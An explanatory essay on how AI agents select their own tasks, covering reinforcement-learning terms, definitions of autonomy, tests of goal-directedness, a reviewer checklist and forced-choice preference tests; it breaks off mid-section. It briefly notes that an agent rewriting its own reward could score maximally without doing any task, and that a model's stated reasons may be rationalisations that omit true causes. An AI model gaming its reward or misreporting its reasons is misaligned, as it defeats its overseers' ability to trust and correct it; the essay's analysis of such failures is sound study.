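# How AI Systems Can Choose Their Own Tasks, and the Rewards and Limits This Requires

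## What it means for an AI system to choose its own tasks

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, acts on it, observes what has changed and acts again. Many current agents consist of a language model (a program trained to produce text) joined to software that carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file, running code or searching the web. Normally, a person gives the agent a task, and the agent works until it judges the task complete, then stops. An agent that keeps a memory and a store of reusable skills between sessions can review what it has done and what it is able to do, then choose a new task without being asked.

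Few systems work this way yet. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical work without experiments, observes that agents can now carry out long tasks but that most of them start only in response to something external, such as a request, a schedule or an event. Ferreira uses the term "activation problem" for the question of whether, before any task begins, the situation calls for anything now, and if so whether to act, ask, wait or hold back.

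### Four levels of choice

The phrase "choosing its own tasks" covers abilities that differ considerably in how much control they give the machine. A hypothetical agent that looks after a software project while its owner sleeps can illustrate the differences.

At the lowest level, an agent chooses its next action, such as opening a log file or rerunning a test. Almost every agent does this. One level up, it chooses a subtask of an assigned task. For example, if its owner asks it to get a broken program running, it might decide to update an outdated library first. Above that, it chooses the task itself, meaning a piece of work with a condition for being finished. Without being asked for anything, it might decide to repair unreliable tests rather than write documentation, or to leave the project alone until morning. At the top level, it would choose the objective, the standing criterion that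 makes one task better than another, such as the owner's convenience, the number of jobs completed or the agent's own improvement.

Whether a piece of work is a subtask or a task depends on who set the condition for finishing it. A badly chosen subtask is usually noticed because the assigned task then fails or takes too long. But a system can complete a badly chosen task perfectly, and the mistake can then be found only by checking the task against the objective.

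Most systems that people describe as choosing their own tasks do so under an objective that a designer or a prompt has fixed. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave the language model Qwen3-4B tools for listing, reading and writing files, and told it to set a task at the start of every run. If a user typed a request, the agent could refine or replace it; otherwise, it had to propose a task itself. Over several unsupervised runs, it decided to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a number of programs for recognising square numbers. It explored its files only when the researchers encouraged it to be curious about its surroundings in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a designer places ahead of the conversation. Nachkov and colleagues attribute the agent's choice of programs to the model's training data, in which such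 exercises are common. They also argue that no agent of this kind escapes its implementation or its system prompt, even when the prompt is as vague as an order to maximise "long-term creative impact".

A prompt can give an agent an objective even if it says there is no task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran agents in back-to-back cycles under a prompt that called them "task-free" and said they could do what they wanted. The same prompt described them as designed for continuous exploration and told them to choose proactively what to explore. An agent that sat idle would therefore have disobeyed part of the prompt, despite being told it could do what it wanted.

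According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), every autonomous system starts with a set of given goals, and an agent is a system that can develop further goals while pursuing the given ones. The new goals affect what the agent experiences and learns, which in turn affects the goals it forms next, so nobody can fully predict its course. Even if a designer fixes the objective at the outset, the agent's working priorities may therefore shift after a long enough run of self-chosen tasks.

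### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The most exact language for these choices comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, divides the world into the agent, which learns and decides, and the environment, which is everything else. In one example, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent is the part of the robot's control system that decides whether to search, wait or recharge. The environment includes the office, the cans, and the robot's own motors and battery. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current state (battery high or low) and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number. In this example, the reward is +1 for each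 can and −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the expected return, the total of the rewards still to come, and this total usually gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted return from time t is

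G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the battery is low. If the robot searches, finds a can, searches again and runs out of power, the return over those two steps is 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.7. If it recharges and then finds a can, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Recharging gives the higher return even though its immediate reward is 0.

Actions in this scheme can be large or small. The chapter's examples range from setting the voltage on a motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school, so taking up a task can also be an action. The chapter defines the environment as whatever the agent cannot change at will. It includes the computation of reward in the environment, even when that computation happens physically inside the robot, because the reward defines the problem the agent has to solve. The standard mathematics can therefore describe an agent that chooses its actions,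 subtasks and tasks, but by construction the agent cannot choose its objective. An agent that could rewrite its own reward could give itself the maximum without completing any task.

An extrinsic reward is for results in the world that someone outside the agent has specified, like the +1 for a can. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own experience or learning, like a bonus for entering a corridor it has never visited. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) argues that the same learning process can use either kind, contrary to the common belief that reinforcement learning allows only extrinsic rewards because the reward reaches the agent from its environment through a separate channel. The "critic" that issues the reward is external only to the learning component, and it can sit inside the robot, much as an animal's reward system sits inside its brain.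 Barto also grants that a formal distinction between the two kinds is "elusive". An intrinsic reward is still not an objective the agent chose, since the designer who wrote the bonus for unvisited corridors decided that novelty should count.

An agent that is to pick tasks night after night also needs memory and skills. Memory consists of records that last from one session to the next and that the agent can read back, such as a file listing which tests failed on which dates. When Nachkov and colleagues' agent failed to record a finished task, it would set itself the same task again in the next run. A skill is a stored, reusable way of acting, such as a script that runs one test fifty times and counts the failures.

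Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave skills a formal version, which they called an option. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the scheme of states, actions and rewards set out above.) They wanted to describe choices that overlap on several scales of time. A traveller decides whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, and eventually which digit to dial next when calling a taxi. An option has three parts:

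- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

In an option for opening a door, the initiation set I contains the states in which a door is present, the policy π reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination condition β ends the option once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. The agent can then use a policy over options to select an option, follow it until it ends, and select again.

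A self-chosen task has much the same structure as an option, but an option can end without succeeding. For example, Sutton and colleagues describe a robot's option for docking with its charger, which ends when the robot either docks or loses sight of the charger. In the simplest kind of option, stopping depends only on the current state, so the rule "give up after four hours" cannot be expressed unless the state includes a clock. For such cases they allow semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

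### Two definitions of autonomy, and a rival

Researchers had a definition of self-directed agents well before language models. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, arranged all entities in three nested classes. An object has a set of attributes and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning any desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals. By these definitions, even a cup that holds someone's coffee is an agent, though not an autonomous one, because it serves that person's goal. It becomes a mere object again when nobody has a use for it. Agents can adopt goals from other agents, but the chain has to begin somewhere, and in Luck and d'Inverno's account it begins with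 agents that generate their own goals.

Unlike a goal, a motivation does not describe a state of the world, but it can give rise to a goal that does. Greed, for example, may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. In another example, a robot on a car production line is motivated by achievement (fixing tyres onto cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). It normally fits tyres, but it may generate the goal of recharging when its power runs low, or of pausing when it is close to overheating. Under this definition, the robot is autonomous because it generates these goals itself in response to its environment, rather than having them imposed on it.

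A designer presumably defined achievement as fixing tyres, so in terms of the four levels, the robot chooses its tasks but the designer has set the objective. The formal model lets motivations change as the environment changes but gives no mechanism for the change, and Luck and d'Inverno say they have not addressed how goals arise from motivations. This is a major gap because two robots with the same three motivations would behave quite differently if one stopped work to recharge at 50% battery and the other at 5%.

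The later term is "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. They write a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates of a point in a maze, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. A goal is therefore close to a task with its finishing condition attached. An agent is not autotelic if engineers train it on goals whose reward functions they wrote, even a thousand of them, or if it earns a bonus for novelty or surprise but represents no goals.

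This definition requires learning, unlike the one from 1995. A fully programmed tyre-fitting robot would count as autonomous under the 1995 definition but not under this one. The file-reading agent of Nachkov and colleagues sets its own tasks, but it also fails the newer definition because its model receives no further training. Success at a task earns no reward and does not change the model.

There is some dispute over how much independence "autonomy" should imply. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) first imagine an agent that decides everything alone, with no regard for anyone's needs, and remark that it would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They adopt a weaker notion and equate autonomy with being autotelic, which means that the agent picks its own goals, though a teacher may still influence how it represents those goals or samples among them.

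Ferreira instead classifies agents by whether someone holds a mandate over them, meaning an authorisation that person can revoke. An agent under a mandate is "delegated" and any other agent is "autonomous", regardless of where its goals came from. The overnight agent would therefore be delegated for Ferreira, but autonomous for Luck and d'Inverno if it has motivations of its own. These verdicts are compatible because Luck and d'Inverno's definition concerns where tasks come from, while Ferreira's concerns who can withdraw permission. Luck and d'Inverno's older definition is more useful for explaining how a system arrives at a task, but it doesn't help decide who should set the objective.

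### The overnight agent's four candidates

Suppose the hypothetical agent has found four candidate tasks, which it could take up next but has not yet selected. The solve rate, s, is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Value to the owner is in arbitrary units, and all the figures are invented.

| Candidate task | Solve rate last month | Solve rate now | Hours needed | Value to the owner |
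|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reformat files | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Repair unreliable tests | 0.40 | 0.55 | 4 | 6 |
| C. Predict random noise in a log | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |
| D. Write documentation | 0.80 | 0.82 | 2 | 5 |

The designer has to give the agent some rule for ranking the tasks, and the obvious one to try is counting successes, with one point for each completed task, whatever the task. The expected score for a single attempt is then the current solve rate, which puts A first at 0.98, followed by D at 0.82, B at 0.55 and C at 0.05. A's lead widens when time is included, since an hour of work yields 0.98 successes on A, 0.41 on D, about 0.14 on B and about 0.01 on C. Whether taking the top entry of such a list counts as a decision is a question for the philosophy of action, but under this rule the agent selects A, reformatting files, and will do it all night if there are always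 more files to reformat.

The count ignores the last column, where B is worth six times as much as A, and the rise in B's solve rate since last month. That rise would matter if the rule scored tasks by what the agent could learn from them. The agent applied its rule correctly, but the objective is flawed. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns of the same problem in chess, where a program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game.

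## Telling a decision from a mere selection

Under the least demanding definition, any procedure that returns one of several tasks makes a decision. The overnight agent made a decision when it put reformatting files at the top of its list, and it would also have made one by rolling a four-sided die. An observer can apply this definition by looking only at the output. But it is of little use to the project's owner, because nothing the owner learns or writes down about the project can change how a die lands. Stricter definitions also specify what the selection must depend on.

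### Picking and choosing

Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, recalls a distinction that the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew between two ways of selecting an alternative. A person chooses when differences in preference determine the selection, and picks when the preferences are symmetrical and no reason favours either side. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives the example of someone who wants a sweet and may take only one from a bowl of identical sweets. Choosing requires a reason, and no reason favours one sweet over another, so the person can only pick. Many daily selections are like this, but she adds that picking need not be trivial, because the reasons can be balanced even when the stakes are high on both sides.

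Reasons can also fail to settle a choice between quite different options. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses "Hard Cases", in which reasons support each option but weighing them does not decide between the options. Repairing tests and writing documentation could be such a case if the owner had never said how much either was worth. *The Concept of Picking* holds that an agent in such a case falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. It also distinguishes picking from following a hunch and from tossing a coin, and holds that picking needs a different kind of justification from choosing.

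In software, the causal process behind a selection is often easy to find. If two tasks have exactly the same score, a ranking program may return whichever comes first in the list, and a language model's selection may depend on the random sampling that produces its text. An agent can therefore choose and pick in the same step. It may reject file reformatting and noise prediction for good reasons, then select between the other two tasks by their position in the list. Shuffling the list and running the agent again will usually reveal this.

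An agent that regularly selects the same option may still be picking, which means selecting without a preference. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Ullmann-Margalit's work describes a shopper who has no preference among soup cans but always takes the left-hand one, because he has made a second-order decision to break all such ties in the same way. An AI agent that selects documentation every night may also be following a fixed tie-break. Separate tests are needed to determine whether its selections are consistent enough to amount to preferences.

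### Acting for reasons

A coin-sorting machine responds to differences between coins, but few people would say that it decides where each coin should go. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learns. In supervised learning, a program learns to reproduce correct answers supplied to it, whereas a reinforcement learner learns only from rewards. Both learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which satisfies the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output helps to bring about, so Butlin concludes that only systems trained this way are agents. Language models don't fit neatly into either category, because developers first train them to predict text and often apply reinforcement learning afterwards.

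Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes two grades of agency. Reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal form. Those that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. One version of the overnight agent might store a number for each task, raising it after a good night and lowering it after a bad one. Another might predict that four hours on the tests would let the owner release the program tomorrow, while four hours on the noisy log would change nothing. The predicted release can serve as the second version's reason for choosing the tests.

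*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends a more generous view of agents that learn by trial and error without a model, comparing them to System 1, psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking. The comparison has some merit, since a driver can brake at a red light for a reason without simulating the collision. For a system that selects tasks, however, forward search makes a practical difference. If the owner deletes every page of documentation, an agent that relies on stored numbers has to waste some nights writing it before its score for documentation falls, while an agent that searches forward can drop the task as soon as it learns about the deletions.

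### Predicting behaviour from a purpose

Applying Butlin's conditions requires knowing how a system was trained or how it computes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead from how an observer predicts what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance bases predictions on the system's construction and the laws of physics. One taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett's view as, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. On this view, an observer can only judge how well that description models the system.

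*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the two stances with some of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance better suits the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would consist largely of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The network would therefore qualify as an agent for this purpose, even though it can play well without the forward search in Butlin's account of acting for reasons.

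Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. A "device" is a system described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is one described by the function it optimises. The observer:

1. lists possible devices and possible agents, with a prior weight for each;
2. calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under all the devices together, M_d, and under all the agents together, M_g;
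3. gives the two classes equal prior odds and computes the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The experiment used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent headed for one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and the cell in front of them, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of rules. Each class received a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's path, so a lower penalty meant better prediction. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the penalty was 18.0 for devices and 37.5 for agents, which strongly favoured the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the penalty was 18.2 for devices and 11.3 for agents, which puts the odds at roughly 940 to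 1 in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a reactive device would have had even more trouble getting there.

The result can depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The penalty for devices was 64.5. The penalty for agents was 92.1 if each agent had to keep a single goal, but 30.3 if agents could occasionally switch. The observer would therefore conclude that the same path probably came from a device, or almost certainly from an agent, depending on whether the hypotheses allowed switching. An observer who left out switching could easily misjudge an overnight agent that moves between tasks. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* also points out that Orseau and colleagues tested only small grid worlds.

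MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the two-way contest with a graded score. They measure how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given utility function (a number for how good each outcome is) than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the supposed pursuer of utility U takes action d in situation s with probability

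π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The parameter β stands for competence. At 0 the actions are random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. The observer picks the β that predicts the system best, then takes the average improvement over a uniform guess among n actions:

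score = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting pursuer also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, whether the mouse succeeds or fails.

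The researchers also ran programs in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell towards 0 as they made the programs act randomly more often. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the programs still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. By the same reasoning, the overnight agent's 98% success rate at reformatting files is weak evidence of what it is trying to achieve.

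The score depends on which outcomes the observer measures. Every deterministic system gets the maximum score when measured by its own actions, because an observer can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very insightful. A reviewer of the overnight agent should score it against effects, such as the number of tests that pass in the morning, rather than the names of the tasks it selected. Even then, a low score doesn't prove that the agent merely selected its tasks, because it may be pursuing an effect the reviewer didn't measure.

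Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that behavioural measures depend on what their formal definitions already assume about goals and agents. They also report conceptual and technical problems with the definition used by MacDermott and colleagues. They think looking inside the system is difficult too, because the result depends on what its internal states mean, and they propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

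### Changing what a selection brings about

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe. The paper uses this example against the test in *Agents and Devices*, which considers only what a system actually does and might therefore mistake the rock for an agent.

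Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two results swap. A mouse that has had a chance to learn of the change should start choosing left.

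Kenton and colleagues distinguish the events in a single trial (the mouse's move, its position, whether it eats) from the mechanisms behind them (the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, the placing of the cheese). The test has three steps:

1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and let the system learn of the change. See whether its decision rule changes.
2. Disconnect the decision from its effects and repeat. If the rule still responds, the system was not responding for the sake of those effects.
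3. Restore the decision's effects, disconnect the outcome under study from anything that follows it, and repeat. If the rule still responds, the system values that outcome for itself and not only as a means.

The mouse values the cheese for itself. It cares about the ice only as long as its position affects whether it eats.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and objectives under several assumptions, including that every agent always responds optimally. Language models do not always do this, so a failure to respond may simply be a mistake, and a fair test needs many repetitions.

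To apply this to the overnight agent, suppose its owner makes documentation worthless in one of two ways. The owner can change its recorded value from 5 to 0, or leave the record alone and delete every new page before anyone reads it. In the second case, the agent's memory contains a series of deletions after a week. The table compares four hypothetical versions of the agent, using the figures given earlier for the four candidate tasks.

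| How the agent selects | Normal selection | Recorded value set to 0 | A week of deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls a die | Any task | Any task | Any task |
| Takes the highest solve rate | A. Reformat files | A | A |
| Multiplies solve rate by a fixed value | D. Write documentation | B. Repair tests | D |
| Multiplies solve rate by a value it revises from memory | D. Write documentation | B | B |

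With the original values, documentation scores 0.82 × 5 = 4.1 and repairing tests scores 0.55 × 6 = 3.3. The version with fixed values drops documentation if somebody edits the record, but this shows only that it responds to its inputs, as a thermostat does. It keeps writing pages that the owner deletes. The version that revises its values switches to repairing tests once its estimate of documentation's value falls below about 4. The version that takes the highest solve rate ignores both changes, but it may still be pursuing something else. To find out, the owner would have to make reformatting fail and see whether this version switched to another task.

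The second step of the test is harder to pass. The owner lets the agent keep selecting tasks but runs a random one whatever it selects, and records this in memory too. An agent that selected documentation for its effects would then have no use for information about the value of documentation. But the last version in the table would keep ranking tasks by its formula, so under a strict reading of the definition it would fail. To pass, an agent would need something closer to the forward search in Butlin's account, with a model that includes the agent's own influence. Most practical agents will probably pass only the first step, but that result is still useful because it shows that their selections can follow a change in the owner's circumstances.

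### Where the system ends

An existing thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the thermostat an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. Similarly, they say that a trained policy is generally not an agent once training stops, but the training process is.

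Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking any of the four requires a prior commitment that could have been different.

The observer's choices most clearly affect where the boundary between a system and its surroundings lies. The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The observer also needs a principle for excluding empty goals, because even a broken thermostat that always sets 20° can be credited with the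 goal of setting 20°. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if the observer counts any change of output, but not if the rule itself must change.

Which row of the table applies to the overnight agent depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the boundary includes both the language model and the memory files, the system changes how it selects after a week of deletions. If it includes only the model, the system is unchanged and has only received a different input. Both descriptions are correct, but the system has adapted only under the first.

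*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on perspective, so it could no longer be an objective feature of the system. It instead ranks systems in three classes by how they process information from outside, with genuine agency possible only in the highest. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, offer no formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. The objection seems to matter less for a reviewer than for a theory of agency. Once the reviewer has fixed the boundary and said what counts as adapting, the results of the deletion experiment are as objective as any other measurement. Trouble arises when a developer uses a wide boundary to claim that the agent decides and a narrow one to disclaim the result.

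### Whose decision was it?

A sceptic may accept all these tests and still argue that the agent decided nothing, because the designer wrote the formula or the prompt supplied the objective. This is right if the prompt is "write documentation tonight". It is less convincing if the prompt is "do whatever helps the owner most", because that prompt doesn't contain the facts that favour one task over another. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the facts. If the agent keeps choosing documentation through a week of deletions, the choice may come straight from the prompt. If it switches to repairing tests, something other than the prompt applied the prompt's criterion to the facts.

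The sceptic can still say that an agent with a borrowed criterion only carries out somebody else's decision. On this view, a real decision would need a criterion that the agent had chosen. But the agent would need a second criterion to choose the first, a third to choose the second, and so on. Unless one of them came from outside, the series would be infinite, and no agent with a beginning could complete it.

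People's rewards also originate outside them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) notes that in AI research an engineer provides the reward function. Some theories of animal reward derive it from the need to keep variables such as body temperature within safe limits, but they rely on evolution to explain those limits. If an outside origin disqualified a decision, people could not make decisions either.

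That reply defeats the general objection but leaves much unanswered. Unlike evolution, an engineer has purposes and can replace the agent's criterion before the next run. The reply also does not show that the agent is responsible for what it selects. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada asks separately whether an agent with a reinforcement learning architecture can be responsible in the sense that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate.

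It also doesn't explain what choosing a criterion well would involve. Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for the rare personal decisions that transform someone's beliefs and values, and argues that the usual notion of rational decision is not sufficient for them. A person who judges such a decision by their present values may have different values afterwards. An agent that could rewrite its objective would face the same difficulty.

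The causal test is also weak at identifying who made a decision when the agent serves its owner faithfully. Kenton and colleagues tried their procedure on a game in which a human and a robot share an objective, and it wrongly assigned all the decisions to a single agent. To divide responsibility between an owner and a loyal agent, a reviewer will need records of who could have changed the selection and when.

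### Reasons the agent gives

An agent built on a language model can usually give a reason for its selection, such as "new users cannot install the program without documentation". The same model generates this reason. Concern for new users may have led to the selection, or the model may have selected documentation because it came last in the list or because such tasks were common in its training data, and then generated a reason that fit the selection.

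Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention and use the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learners and language models from behaviour, without relying on what a model reports about itself. An agent's stated reason can then be tested as a prediction. If the agent says it selected documentation because new users need it, the owner can give it a complete installation guide and run the selection again. If the agent still selects documentation but gives another reason, the first reason was not necessary to the result. The first reason may still have been true, because several considerations could each have been enough to put documentation first.

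The owner can get clearer evidence by changing something the agent did not mention, such as the order of the list or the name of a file, while leaving the merits of every task unchanged. If the agent then selects a different task and again cites the needs of new users, its explanation has left out a cause. Where the agent writes out its reasoning before selecting, the owner can also replace that reasoning with an argument for repairing tests. If the agent still selects documentation, the written reasoning had little effect on its selection.

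Inspecting the network directly might eventually replace some of these experiments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that inspection could show which outcomes a system is aiming at, and they plan to apply their own measure to a network's internal states. In 2024, however, they considered this kind of reverse engineering in its infancy. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection would also apply, because someone would still have to establish that a given internal state means "new users need this".

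### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who can edit the agent's prompt and memory and rerun its selections can do the following checks, repeating each one enough times to account for random variation.

1. **Boundary.** Write down whether the model, memory, prompt, scheduling software and owner are inside or outside the system, and keep to this throughout.
2. **Assignment.** Read the prompt for a named task. If it names one, the agent is carrying out an instruction.
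3. **Ties.** Shuffle the candidate tasks. A selection that follows list position is a pick.
4. **Recorded value.** Set the recorded value of the selected task to zero. If nothing changes, try the other quantities the agent might be using, such as solve rate or time.
5. **Actual effects.** Restore the record, make the task useless in practice, and leave the evidence in memory. Count the nights until the selection changes.
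6. **Influence.** Run a random task whatever the agent selects, and let it find out. Check whether its selections still track the value of the tasks.
7. **Rival explanations.** Compare how well an objective predicts past selections with how well a simple rule does, such as "take the shortest task". Measure the objective by effects in the project, not by the agent's text.
8. **Stated reasons.** Change a fact the agent cited, then one it did not cite, and compare the new selection and explanation with the old.

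## Testing whether a model prefers some tasks to others

Suppose the owner of the overnight agent drops the formula and lets the language model rank the tasks itself. On Monday the model ranks writing documentation above repairing the tests. On Tuesday the owner shortens "write documentation for new users" to "write docs" and moves it to the bottom of the list, and the model now ranks it below repairing the tests. The project hasn't changed, so the task's wording or position, which the owner never meant as an instruction, has decided what the agent works on that night. A ranking that changes like this is not a stable basis for choosing between tasks.

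A ranking can also be circular. An agent that prefers documentation to tests, tests to reformatting, and reformatting to documentation could keep switching tasks and never finish one. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, add that outsiders could exploit unstable preferences by offering a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the model worse off. They use "preference" only to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

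### The forced-choice procedure

In a forced choice, the model sees two options and must name one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two states of the world, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. A full test of task preferences has five steps:

1. Put each pair of tasks to the model many times, because its answers vary at random. Mazeika and colleagues generally used each prompt ten times.
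2. Ask in both orders and combine the answers.
3. Repeat the questions in different words.
4. Check sets of three tasks for cycles, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.
5. Use some of the answers to fit a utility for each task, and see how well these utilities predict the rest.

The fitting step assumes that preferences are roughly complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two tasks, the model prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if preferring x to y and y to z always goes with preferring x to z. Since real answers are noisy, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each option as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

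P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a difference of 1 into 0.84.

The invented counts below come from asking about three of the overnight agent's tasks, ten times in each order.

| Comparison | Wins in first position | Wins in second position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
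| Documentation over tests | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Tests over reformatting | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Documentation over reformatting | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |

Every task wins more often when it comes first, but the order of the totals is clear. For simplicity, set each variance to ½, so that the denominator is 1, and set the utility of reformatting to 0. Tests beat reformatting 80% of the time and Φ(0.84) = 0.80, so tests get 0.84. Documentation beats tests 70% of the time and Φ(0.52) = 0.70, so documentation gets 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.36. With these utilities, documentation should beat reformatting with probability Φ(1.36) = 0.91, or about 18 times in 20, which agrees with the last row. If reformatting had won that comparison 14 times in 20, the majority preferences would have formed a cycle, and no three utilities could have reproduced them.

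Counting cycles requires a baseline. A model that answers three pairs at random produces one of eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles, so it produces a cycle 25% of the time. A model with an orderly ranking also produces some cycles if its answers are noisy. If a researcher draws one answer per pair using the shares in the table, the probability of a cycle is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.11. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies preferences among films, describes a comparison with both baselines, using a coin-flipper and a simulated chooser that follows the fitted strengths.

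### How consistent current models are

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 models among 500 outcomes. Most outcomes were events, such as receiving a kayak, but some were pieces of work, such as spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics. Larger models were less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the probability of a cycle was below 1% in the largest. A utility function fitted to a model's answers also predicted them more accurately for larger models. However, the models only named the letter of the option they preferred, and their choices had no consequences.

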